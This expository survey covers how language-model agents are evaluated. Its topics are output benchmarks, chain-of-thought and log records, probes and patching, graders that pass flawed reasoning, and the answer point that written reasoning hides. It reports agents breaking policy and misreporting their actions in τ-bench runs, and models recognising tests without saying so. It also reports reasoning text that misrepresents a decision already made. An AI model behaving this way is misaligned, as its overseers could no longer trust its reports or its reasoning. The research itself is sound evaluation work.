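# Output benchmarks and internal-state evaluation of language-model agents

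## What answers, written reasoning and internal measurements record

A language-model agent is a language model that takes a series of actions in an environment, often with tools such as a database or a web browser and sometimes alongside other agents. Researchers and companies mostly compare these agents using output benchmarks, which score only the final answer, action or result. Internal-state evaluation covers methods that examine how the agent reached that outcome. In these studies, "internal" can refer to the reasoning a model writes before it answers, text it writes where other agents cannot read it, or the numbers its network computes, and a finding about one may not hold for the others.

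*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on 750 questions about de-identified hospital records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent had to look up laboratory values and notes, find the guideline that applied, and return one of four verdicts: yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous. The paper uses "agent" for the entity that does the task and "system" for the whole configuration, including the model, its instructions, its tools and the software that connects them (the harness). A score belongs to the system. The harness seemed to matter more than the strength of the model for how often the cited evidence supported the claims in a report, since six unrelated models on one shared harness scored within 0.03 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1.

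### The records an evaluator can use

The final result is the easiest record to obtain, because anyone with an account can send the model a task and check the outcome against an answer key, a software test or an expert's verdict.

The chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. The model generates both in the same way, one word or piece of a word at a time, each depending on what came before. OpenAI does not show customers the raw reasoning text of its hosted models but offers a summary on request, according to its *Reasoning models*. Anthropic also withholds the raw text. According to its developer documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns it, a different model writes the summary, and many current models show no reasoning text unless the customer asks for it. Developers who run gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights OpenAI has released, can read the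 full chain of thought, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* gives conventions for passing it on. Some outside evaluators get more access to companies' models by private arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for the pilot exercise reported in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Researchers without such an arrangement have to choose between a summary of a leading model's reasoning and the full reasoning of an open model.

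In addition to an agent's chain of thought, evaluators can read a log of the searches, commands and messages it sent, in order. The surrounding software keeps this log, so the agent cannot misdescribe its actions there. Chatrath and colleagues used only the log and the final report, and did not try to score private reasoning. When a report's description of a check conflicted with the log, their grader relied on the log. A log shows which laboratory values an agent retrieved, but not how the agent interpreted them.

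Private monologue is text that an agent writes where researchers can see it but other agents cannot. For *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?*, Fukui (2026) ran over 600 simulations in which ten agents talked for 16 turns while a scripted facilitator raised the social pressure on them. Each agent could speak to the whole group, whisper to chosen agents, or write a monologue. The experimenter controls the whole setup and can read every monologue, but the agents may hardly write any. In one Japanese-language condition of a companion study, *Alignment Backfire* (2026), the monologue rate was 20.5% for Qwen, 5.9% for Llama and 0.8% for GPT-4o mini. *Alignment Backfire* interprets the last figure as a sign that the model has closed the channel through which an inner tension would show. That could be right, but a model that has no such tension, or that puts little text in optional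 fields, would produce the same figure.

All the records described so far consist of text or actions that the model produced. The label "private" describes who reads a monologue, which is still output that the model may shape for a reader as it shapes an answer. Only activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, come from inside the network. Every layer has a long list of them for each piece of text, and the last layer turns its list into probabilities for the next word. Someone who has the model's weights can run the model and copy these lists at any point.

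People cannot interpret activations directly, so researchers commonly use probes or patching. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect particular information in activations. For example, a researcher might record activations while a model reads thousands of short stories, train the classifier to identify the stories in which a character is mistaken, and test it on new stories. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. Researchers can test whether it does by patching, which means replacing activations from one run with those from another and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. If two stories differ only in what a character saw, and copying activations from the first into a run on the second makes the model give the first story's answer, then those activations help produce the answer.

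Lack of access is the main practical limit on internal evaluation. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) prefer written traces as evidence, partly because the developers of many leading systems share neither weights nor activations, so outsiders cannot evaluate those systems internally. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers who sign it to give independent evaluators adequate access to their models, with some exceptions, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists activations and chains of thought among the examples of such access. Apollo Research (2026), itself an outside evaluator, argues that access this deep is becoming necessary because a model can recognise that it is being tested without writing so in its chain of thought.

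### When the result and the process disagree

A result can be right or wrong, and the process behind it can be sound or unsound, which makes four combinations. Three of them occur in the data from *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026). Three leading models each answered 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and showed their work in numbered steps. The researchers separately labelled whether the final answer was right and which step, if any, first contained a false claim. The 237 solutions divide as follows.

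| | No false step | At least one false step |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 130 | 24 |
| **Wrong answer** | 0 | 83 |

The empty cell for sound reasoning with a wrong answer is expected in physics, where a sound derivation from a well-posed question leads to the right answer. It also depends on a correct answer key. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions and found that 16 had incorrect or physically defective reference answers. They used corrected answers for the questions they kept. With the original key, some sound solutions would probably have been marked wrong.

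When agents investigate an open-ended record, the quality of the investigation and the correctness of the verdict can differ. Chatrath and colleagues describe a patient with cirrhosis for whom the hospital never did the fluid test that would have confirmed or excluded an abdominal infection, so the correct verdict was "not enough data". Of the 16 systems, only GPT-5.6 Sol flagged the missing work-up, and it took no prohibited shortcut, yet it returned a definite "no". Three other systems returned the correct verdict without meeting any of the criteria for a proper investigation.

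Two agents can get the same score on an output benchmark even if one reaches a much larger share of its correct results by an unsound process. Suppose each agent scores 90 out of 100. Agent A reached 81 of its correct results soundly and 9 unsoundly, so its unsound share is 10%. Agent B reached 45 soundly and 45 by a shortcut that happened to work, so its unsound share is 50%. If the tasks change so that the unsound methods stop working, A's score falls to 81 and B's to 45. Doleh and Chinnam (2026) make the same argument in *Multi-Dimensional Assessment for AI Cognition (MAAC)*, comparing a system that reaches 90% by matching patterns with another that reaches 90% by multi-step inference.

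Real systems also differ in this way, though less starkly. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the correct verdict in 66.8% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 66.4%. Excluding verdicts reached through a prohibited shortcut, such as inferring a diagnosis from a billing code alone, lowered these figures to 60.8% and 56.1%. About 9% of Luna's correct verdicts and nearly 16% of mini's were therefore judged to have used a shortcut. GPT-5.5 graded each investigation against rules that clinicians wrote. It was also one of the 16 systems tested and had the smallest drop of all. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge and examine this lack of independence.

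The share of right answers with unsound reasoning also depends heavily on what counts as unsound. In the physics data, 24 of 154 right answers, or about 16%, came with a false step. But in eight of the 24, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model corrected it before the conclusion; in seven, it was in a side remark; and in another seven, it was a calculation slip that did not affect the requested answer. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer, and counting only those lowers the share to 1.3%. The labels are also uncertain. When the human and AI annotators both marked a first false step, they chose the same one only about half the time, and the lead author had to settle 16 of the 24 cases. Both percentages describe the same solutions, so either one is hard to interpret without the rule used to judge soundness.

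*GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that marks each step of a model's reasoning about a supplied text, found that 49.5% of solutions with at least one unfaithful step still ended in the right answer. The share of right answers that came from such solutions could be far smaller if most solutions had no unfaithful steps. In the physics data, 24 of 107 flawed solutions (22%) reached a correct result, and those 24 made up 16% of the 154 correct results.

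How often a correct result comes with flawed reasoning also depends on the task. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared mathematics problems with a task in which a model says which of two replies is better and explains why. Result and process almost never disagreed in mathematics, where there are so many possible answers that invalid reasoning seldom reaches the right one. In the two-way choice, models often picked the correct reply but gave a flawed critique. This difference is expected, since random guessing would be correct half the time. Its size is uncertain because the study judged critiques by their similarity to human ones, so a good critique that made a different point would score lower.

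### Judging a measurement

A ceiling effect occurs when scores lie so close to the maximum that a test cannot show differences between conditions. One check in *CliniCARE-Bench* tested whether the record numbers cited in a report occurred in the material the agent had retrieved. All 16 systems scored between 0.985 and 1.000, so the check could not separate them. A stricter check on the same reports tested whether the cited evidence supported the claim, and scores ranged from 0.869 to 0.971. Ceiling effects are widespread in output benchmarks. Doleh and Chinnam cite a survey in which nearly half of 60 benchmarks showed saturation. Two groups of agents that both score 99% may still reason differently, and the score cannot be used to tell whether they do.

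Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is named for. Developers often present MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects, as a test of reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues quote an item from it that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A model can answer from memory if it has seen the phrase "appeal to ignorance", but a person could hardly deduce the phrase by reasoning alone. Construct validity also matters for measures of process. Fukui counts words and phrases to measure deliberation and recognition of others, and calls these counts candidate indices, not validated scales.

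An effect size expresses the difference between two group means in standard deviations, so that readers can compare studies that use different scales:

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / pooled standard deviation

If agents refer to each other by name an average of 12 times per simulation under one instruction and 10 times under another, with a standard deviation of 4 in both groups, d is 0.5. Small samples make d slightly too large. Hedges' g, which Fukui reports, corrects for this by multiplying d by about 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of observations. With 15 simulations in each group, the factor is 0.973 and g is 0.49. Neither d nor g measures construct validity. Even a large effect would show only that agents use names much more often under one instruction than the other, which doesn't establish that they recognise each other.

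### Validity, faithfulness and regard for others

Studies of "how the agent reasoned" often run together three questions that can have different answers for the same piece of work.

Nwadike and colleagues call a written reasoning trace valid when each step is correct under the rules of its field and the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion. They propose two scores. The step validity rate is the average share of correct steps in a solution, and the verified solution rate is the share of solutions in which every step is correct. A ten-step solution with one incorrect step counts as 0.9 toward the first score and 0 toward the second.

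Another question is whether the written reasoning matches the reasoning that produced the answer. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on. They suggest testing this by altering a step that ought to affect the answer and seeing whether the answer changes. If it does not, the trace is weak evidence about the computation behind it. A trace can be valid but unfaithful, as when a model remembers an answer and then writes a flawless derivation, or faithful but invalid, as when a model relies on a wrong formula and writes that formula down. The physics labels and the hospital rubrics assess soundness, not faithfulness. The term "unfaithful" is also used in different ways. In *GRACE*, it can describe a step where the model bypasses the supplied text and draws on remembered facts, which concerns the support for the step, not whether the model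 relied on that step.

The remaining question is whether the agent took others into account. Doing so requires theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or know, and to use that understanding. Suppose an agent moves a meeting to a larger room because twelve people have accepted and the first room seats eight. Its reasoning is valid, and its chain of thought may report that reasoning exactly. But one of the twelve is travelling and will not see the updated invitation before she arrives. If the agent never considers what she knows, she goes to the wrong room, and a benchmark that checks only the calendar entry still marks the task as done.

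## Correct answers reached through invalid reasoning

A person can check a final answer against an answer key in seconds, but must read the whole solution to judge its reasoning. Researchers with thousands of solutions to judge therefore often use a language model as the grader, so their estimates of how often correct answers rest on invalid reasoning depend on which errors the grader detects. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested graders on written mathematics solutions with correct final answers but invalid reasoning.

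### The planted flaws

The VAIR dataset (short for "valid answer, invalid reasoning") contains 1,001 such solutions. The researchers made each one by introducing one of four flaws into a known good solution. The problems are mostly grade-school word problems and school competition problems.

In 258 cases, the researchers deleted a fact from the question but left the solution alone, so the solution relies on a number missing from the question. In 259, they shuffled the steps. One shuffled solution, about a man watching a 52-hour show, adds 22 hours to 11 hours before deriving either number. In 228, they removed a step. In one of these problems, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The altered solution finds that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then states that the stops were 25 miles apart, leaving out the step that subtracts 15. For the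 other 256, the model Gemini 3 Flash wrote circular arguments that assert the right answer in learned-sounding language. One cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to justify an answer of 20 toy trucks. The researchers checked all the altered solutions by hand.

VAIR comes with two control sets of 861 solutions each. One pairs sound reasoning with right answers, and the other pairs flawed reasoning with wrong answers. A grader that just solves the problem and compares answers would do well on both controls but fail on VAIR.

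Sun and colleagues tested 195 adults in the United States and nine models: four from OpenAI (o1, GPT 5, GPT 5.4 and GPT 6 Astra), three from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6), DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Graders gave each solution a mark from 0 to 3, using a rubric and six worked examples. A grade counted as correct if a sound solution got 3 or a flawed one got less than 3. Each person solved three problems and graded nine solutions.

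| Task | Nine models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the original problem | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| Passing sound solutions | 90.5% to 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Rejecting flawed solutions with wrong answers | 97.4% to 99.9% | 80.3% |
| Rejecting flawed solutions with right answers | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

The oldest of OpenAI's four models, o1, has the lowest score in the last row. GPT 5 rejected 51.6% of the flawed solutions with right answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 78.9%. Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine models, rejected 83.4%, so it still gave full marks to about one flawed solution in six. The models caught most circular arguments, but many struggled with shuffled steps and all did poorly on missing steps.

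People were only 6.3 percentage points less accurate at grading these solutions than at solving problems, and they graded more accurately than most of the models. However, their problems all came from the grade-school set, while the models also graded competition problems, on which they did worse. People also marked more harshly, wrongly penalising 16.9% of sound solutions, against 3.4% to 9.5% for the models. When the rate of wrong penalties is subtracted from the rate of deserved ones, the best model, Claude Fable 5, scores at least 73 points, compared with about 58 for people and 42 to 48 for GPT 5.

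Some of the planted flaws are easier to excuse than others. GPT 5.4 gave full marks to the shuffled solution to the problem about the 52-hour show after recomputing every number, remarking on the odd order and finding no contradiction. Some teachers would probably do the same, although the instructions included a shuffled solution as an example of work that deserves 1 out of 3. The rubric lists logical leaps as a serious error, but none of the six examples shows one, and people were close to chance on missing steps too. Low scores on missing steps may partly reflect disagreement about how much a student has to write down.

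In the two flawed sets, the solutions with wrong answers contain ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a misread question, while those with right answers contain the four planted flaws. Sun and colleagues generated 240 new wrong-answer solutions in the style of the originals to test whether writing style explained the fall in accuracy. Five models still rejected between 88.8% and 99.6% of them. This test did not control for the kind of mistake, so the right answer may account for only part of the fall.

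### Graders trained to score steps

A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution. Developers use these scores to choose between solutions or to reward good steps in training. Sun and colleagues tested three such models, along with Jev, a model that scores a whole solution at once. All four rejected flawed solutions less often when the final answer was right (41.6% to 67.8%) than when it was wrong (69.5% to 93.8%). Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which rejected the most flawed solutions with right answers, caught 91% of the circular arguments and 49% of the missing steps. It also rejected about a fifth of the sound solutions.

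Sun and colleagues suggest two causes but test neither. A process reward model may score each step largely by itself, and a step that follows a gap can look correct in isolation. The training labels may also be wrong. Developers often label a step cheaply by having a language model finish the solution from that point many times and recording how often it reaches the right answer. A capable model will often fill in a missing step, so the flawed solution gets a high label.

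A grader can better detect unsound reasoning when it has criteria for the particular problem. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to score solutions against criteria written for each problem. They measured how well it found right answers with unsound reasoning using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a grader finds most of the unsound solutions and raises few false alarms. Their grader scored 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a small model given only a general list of error types and 0.38 for a process reward model.

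Mang and colleagues then trained another model using the new grader's scores instead of rewarding only the final answer. Solutions that gave the right answer without a derivation fell from 175 to 50, while solutions with errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. They attribute the rise to longer, more detailed solutions, which leave more room for error. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the criteria and judged the final results, though a comparison with human labels found no bias in its judgments toward the new model.

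Rewarding individual steps does not always produce better reasoning. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small model on grade-school problems, rewarding it for each step that matched a reference calculation. This model answered 63.7% of test questions correctly, compared with 53.8% for a version rewarded only for final answers. But in a sample of 45 questions, its reasoning was logically well formed in only 22%, compared with 40% for the other version. The sample is small, but the result contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that step rewards lead to more valid reasoning.

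### Why graders pass flawed solutions

Sun and colleagues attribute much of the failure to answer confirmation bias, in which a right answer makes the grader more likely to accept the steps before it. They looked for this bias first in the graders' chains of thought and then in their activations.

Claude Haiku 5.5 read the graders' chains of thought, or the companies' summaries of them where the full text was withheld. It labelled whether each grader solved the problem itself first or followed the solution line by line, and whether it rejected the flaw, missed it, or noticed something odd and excused it. Graders often solved the problem first, and they often missed or excused the flaw when the final answer was right. DeepSeek R1, for example, passed the cycling solution, reasoning that the student must have used the 15 miles without writing it down. GPT 6 Astra passed the toy-truck solution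 and credited the student with an equation the student had not written. Graders rarely made such excuses when the answer was wrong.

The labels are rough. Haiku agreed with a human annotator on about three-quarters of 100 examples. Its instructions also defined solving the problem first as a workflow in which the grader then "glosses over" the student's steps, so the category partly assumes the link between solving first and missing flaws. A chain of thought also may not reflect what produced the verdict, so the researchers examined activations too.

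Sun and colleagues studied four models whose weights are public (GPT-oss-20B and three sizes of Qwen3). For each model, they trained a probe to distinguish sound solutions that the model later passed from flawed ones that it later rejected. The probe used activations from the end of each solution, before the model began to grade it. On new examples of both kinds, the probe for GPT-oss-20B was right about 89% of the time, but on flawed solutions that the model passed, it was right less than half the time. Sun and colleagues conclude that a right answer can corrupt the model's representation of invalid reasoning.

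These results could equally mean that the probe learned to predict the model's verdict instead of the validity of the reasoning, since the verdict always matched the truth in the training examples. Such a probe would fail on exactly the solutions that the model misjudged. The same ambiguity affects a further test, which applied probes at ten points in the grader's chain of thought. For flawed solutions that GPT-oss-20B went on to pass, the probe's estimate that the solution was valid rose from about 0.5 to above 0.8 just before the verdict. The rise could mean that a right answer gradually overrode the model's doubts about the reasoning, or only that the model was forming its verdict.

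Training a probe on all the groups, including the misjudged solutions, avoids this problem. In the main text, Sun and colleagues report that even this probe stayed near chance on the flawed solutions that GPT-oss-20B had accepted. The appendix's breakdown by type of flaw gives a different impression.

| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B verdict correct | Probe correct | Qwen3-235B verdict correct | Probe correct |
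|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular argument | 93.7% | 97.3% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% | 66.4% | 73.2% | 78.0% |
| Shuffled steps | 22.8% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| Missing step | 41.1% | 56.9% | 37.5% | 70.0% |

GPT-oss-20B passed 77.2% of the shuffled solutions, yet the probe classified 84.0% of them correctly. If the model passed the same share of the probe's test set, the probe must have recognised at least 79% of the shuffled solutions that the model passed. The activations therefore contained information about the shuffling that the model's verdicts did not reflect. This does not show that the model represented the order as a flaw, because a probe can detect an unusual order even if the model has not judged whether it matters. For missing premises, the probe did little better than the model.

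Sun and colleagues used patching to test whether a solution's final answer affects a model's verdict on it. They took flawed solutions that the model had judged correct, made copies with the final answer raised by one, and replaced the activations at the original answer with those from the copy. Patching every layer changed between 52.2% (Qwen3-4B) and 85.6% (Qwen3-235B) of the verdicts from correct to incorrect. Changing the printed number changed a similar share, 50.5% to 87.3%. Patching only the layer where the probe worked best changed 14.2% to 47.2%.

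These results show that the answer influences the verdict, but not that the right answer had kept the model from noticing a flaw in the reasoning. The patched solution has a new error, its wrong answer, and a grader that ignored the reasoning entirely would change its verdicts in the same way. In one example, GPT-oss-20B passed a circular argument about simplifying an expression. After patching, it rejected the solution because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, and the quoted explanation does not mention the circularity. Patching sound solutions in the same way would show how many verdicts change merely because of the wrong number.

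### What grading errors do to an estimate

Models that grade reasoning tend to pass it when the answer is right. Grading errors can distort an estimate of how many correct answers rest on unsound reasoning. Suppose a model gives 1,000 correct answers, 100 of which rest on unsound reasoning. A grader detects 52% of the unsound solutions, which is GPT 5's rate on VAIR, and wrongly flags 9.5% of the sound ones, which is GPT 6 Astra's rate and the highest of the nine models. The grader would flag 52 unsound solutions and about 86 sound ones, so only 38% of its flags would be correct, and it would pass the other 48 unsound solutions.

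The grader would flag about 13.8% of the correct answers as unsound, when 10% are. This estimate is fairly close only because missed flaws and false alarms partly cancel out. If just 10 of the 1,000 answers were unsound, the grader would flag about 5 of them and 94 sound ones, giving an estimate of 9.9% instead of 1%. If 300 were unsound, the estimate would be about 22% instead of 30%.

With p for the true unsound share, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate:

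reported share = p × d + (1 − p) × f

A researcher who knows d and f can work backwards to the true share:

p = (reported share − f) / (d − f)

This correction works only if the researcher measured both rates on solutions like those in the study. The rates from VAIR may not apply, because its flaws are planted and models' own mistakes may be easier or harder to spot.

### How often right answers rest on unsound reasoning

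*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* estimates how often models reach correct answers through unsound reasoning, both in mathematics and in choosing between two replies. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the rate was "extremely low" for every model. When models chose between two replies, a flawed critique accompanied 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44.2% of those from a smaller model trained for the task. VAIR does not measure this rate, since its researchers chose which solutions to damage.

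Gemini 2.5 Pro graded both tasks, but its accuracy was checked on only 49 examples, all from the task of choosing between replies. It agreed with the human labels about 92% of the time when it compared a critique's main points with those of a human critique, but its accuracy fell to 73% without one. In mathematics it compared each solution with a reference solution, which may have helped, but the 49 examples don't measure how many flaws it missed there. If it has the weakness that VAIR found in other models, the true rate in mathematics is higher than reported.

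Mang and colleagues examined correct answers to mathematics problems from a small model trained only on final answers, and found many unsound solutions. They sorted the errors into six types. In one type, the model tests a few cases and states a general rule. In another, it divides by a quantity without checking that it is not zero. In what they call a miracle step, the correct expression appears with nothing to support it.

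They then gave leading models 32 questions and checked the reasoning behind the right answers. It was unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary problems, because the researchers had picked questions on which the small model's reasoning was unsound every time it answered correctly. The counts can also include errors that did not affect the answer. In the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues labelled, leaving out harmless and corrected errors reduced the share with unsound reasoning from 16% to 1.3%.

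Some of the miracle steps may come from memory. Mang and colleagues had the small model answer each question without writing any reasoning, and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the questions on which the model had produced miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other kinds of unsound solution. In one of the four test sets, the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time. The model therefore had some information about the answer before writing a derivation, though it might have estimated the answer from features of the question instead of remembering it. Changing the numbers in the question would help distinguish these explanations.

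Differences in problem difficulty probably explain some of the disagreement between these studies. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues had people check solutions with correct answers step by step, ignoring minor errors that did not affect the result. For the model they compared across three problem sets, the share of these solutions that were unsound rose with difficulty. This suggests that unsound solutions are rare on problems that are easy for a model and more common near the limit of its ability. The study used models from 2024 that did not write long chains of thought, so the rates may be out of date. The form of the question may also matter. In *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), people graded solutions to olympiad problems. Models used trial and error or generalised from a few cases more often when a problem had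 a definite final answer, and invented facts more often when it did not.

Models that are similarly accurate at choosing between two replies can give very different reasons for their choices. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on such choices and measured how many of the human experts' reasons each model also gave. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose correctly about equally often, but o3-mini matched only about half as many of the experts' reasons. In one case, both correctly preferred the second of two sets of advertisements. The experts noted that the first set omitted the product's name and exceeded the length limit. o3 found both faults, while o3-mini preferred the second set for its emoji and its heading, which claimed to respect the limit.

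The best models matched only about 40% of the experts' reasons. Models received no credit for good reasons that the experts did not mention, and each had to give a fixed number of reasons, such as five, while the experts gave up to seven.

### Successful agent runs that broke the rules

A solution to a mathematics problem contains only steps and an answer, but an agent's run also includes actions and statements to people about what the agent has done. Auditors of a successful run can check these actions and statements against a log without access to the agent's chain of thought. This can reveal that the agent broke a rule, but not whether bad reasoning caused the violation.

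SWE-bench gives models reported problems to fix in real programs and scores each fix by running tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that some fixes passed all of the developers' own tests but were still wrong. One cause was vague problem reports, which could lead a tool to fix something other than what the person who reported the problem meant.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, audited runs on τ-bench, in which an agent helps simulated customers of an airline or an online shop. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each task. GPT-5 then read the company's policy, the expected solution and the full transcript, and judged whether the agent had

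- respected the customer's wishes,
- answered the customer's questions,
- followed the company's rules,
- described those rules correctly,
- reported its own actions truthfully, and
- reported the retrieved data accurately.

A run that reached the right result but failed any of these checks counted as a "corrupt success".

Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs were corrupt, depending on the model and the setting. The effect on reliability was even larger. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58% of the shop tasks, but when a success also had to pass the six checks, no model did so on more than 24% of tasks in either setting.

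False alarms could account for some of these failures, because a single one is enough to disqualify a run. If the grader wrongly failed clean runs 5% of the time on each of the six checks, and the errors were independent, it would disqualify 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, of clean runs. The 5% is only an illustration, but at that rate a corrupt share near the bottom of the reported range could come largely from grading errors. For grading errors to explain a share of 78%, the grader would have to be much less accurate. GPT-5 also graded its own runs along with those of the other two models. Cao and colleagues analysed 131 cases by hand and found different patterns of violation in each model. They also found faults in the benchmark, including task definitions that omitted legitimate solutions and successes due only to quirks in the simulated customer.

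The seriousness of violations matters as well as their number. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) introduces AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses a language model to check the agent's runs against them. In one example, an airline customer asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find and cancel duplicate bookings. The agent cancelled the right two flights and received full marks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, but AgentPex gave the run 85 out of 100. It found four small faults of style, such as telling the customer that the itinerary "now makes more sense", and four messages that combined text with a command, which the rules forbid. With 68 rules about output and 36 about the order of actions, a long run can easily break at least one. AgentPex also found that the agent had not looked up the bookings again after cancelling them. This did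 no harm, but if a cancellation had failed without an error message, the agent would have told the customer that it had gone through.

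## Whether written reasoning shows when the answer was settled

An agent's log records what it did and in what order, but not when it settled on doing it. The chain of thought may not show this either. Although it reads like a record of someone weighing options and then choosing, the model may settle on its answer before it writes most of the text. The remaining text may then be unneeded, and it may also give a false account of why the model chose the answer or how sure it was.

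### Three ways to find the point of settling

A model that writes forty paragraphs about a four-option question before answering B may have already settled on B by paragraph five. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to check whether this had happened.

The first uses a probe that the researchers train to predict the model's final choice, whether or not it is correct, from the activations up to a random point in the text. On a new question, the probe gives a probability for each option at every point. If it gives B 95% at paragraph five, the activations already contain information that points to B.

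Forced answering means cutting the chain of thought short and making the model answer at once. The researchers delete everything after paragraph five, insert the marker that ends the reasoning, and add the opening of an answer so that the model next produces a letter. They then read the probabilities it assigns to A, B, C and D. This needs no training, but it does need access to the raw reasoning, which several leading developers withhold.

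In the third method, a second model reads the text so far and predicts which option the first model will choose. Boppana and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash. They told it not to solve the question, to treat mere discussion of an option as neutral, and to answer "N/A" if the text did not yet lean towards any option. Its predictions show what a careful reader could learn from the text alone. If the probe and the forced answer both point to B at paragraph five but the second model cannot predict B until paragraph thirty, the text reveals the choice later than the other two methods do.

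### Easy and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues applied all three methods to two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The questions came from a corrected version of MMLU, where many questions mainly test recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

A linear probe reads the activations at a single word or piece of a word. The best one predicted DeepSeek-R1's final choice on MMLU only 31.85% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. At an arbitrary point in a long text, the probe may be reading a comma or part of an equation, whose activations may not contain the answer. An attention probe reads the activations for all the text so far and learns how much weight to give each part. It was right 87.98% of the time, averaged over all points in the text. The same kind of probe trained on random labels scored 28.24%, which suggests that the successful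 one was reading information already in the activations. Because the linear probe missed this information, a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted the final choice well above chance from the start, while the reader lagged behind. With DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the gap by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose as the text went on. If the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 100% and the reader's from 20% to 100%, the probe gains 20 points and the reader 80, a gap of 0.6. A gap near zero means that the reader's accuracy rose about as fast as the probe's.

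| | Probe and reader | Forced answering and reader |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1, MMLU** | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| **DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond** | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| **GPT-OSS, MMLU** | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| **GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond** | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The probes were less accurate on GPQA-Diamond, which Boppana and colleagues attribute to harder questions that the model has to reason through. They had trained the probes only on MMLU, but further training on a few GPQA-Diamond questions barely changed the probes' accuracy. For DeepSeek-R1, forced answering, which uses no trained probe, also gives nearly the same gap as the probes. The difference between easy and hard questions is much smaller for GPT-OSS, whose gap on the hard set is still about half its gap on the easy set.

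In one MMLU run, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, and the probe gave one option over 90% before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading did not change. The text therefore made the question seem more open than it was. In a run about Python, by contrast, the probe favoured the answer for an older version of the language until step 38, when the model noted the difference between versions and both the text and the probe switched answers.

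The paper's abstract says that backtracking and sudden realisations occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading. The detailed results are weaker. Boppana and colleagues called a run highly confident if the probe gave the final answer at least 90% from the first step onwards, which was true of 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 0.020 changes of course per step in those runs, a little under half the rate of 0.045 in the others. Individual changes of course also did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's reading. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a shift on MMLU, but not on GPQA-Diamond, and the results depended heavily on how many steps the researchers looked ahead. Frequent expressions of doubt are therefore some evidence that a model is unsure, but a single "wait" does not reliably show that it has just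 changed its mind.

### Whether a readable answer is a settled one

A probe that predicts the answer may be detecting something other than a decision. Just before a model names an option, its activations must contain the information needed to name it, even if the model is about to reject that option. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained two probes on the same activations, one to predict the option the model would mention next and one to predict its final answer. They chose points where the model was about to mention a wrong option and had not yet named the right one.

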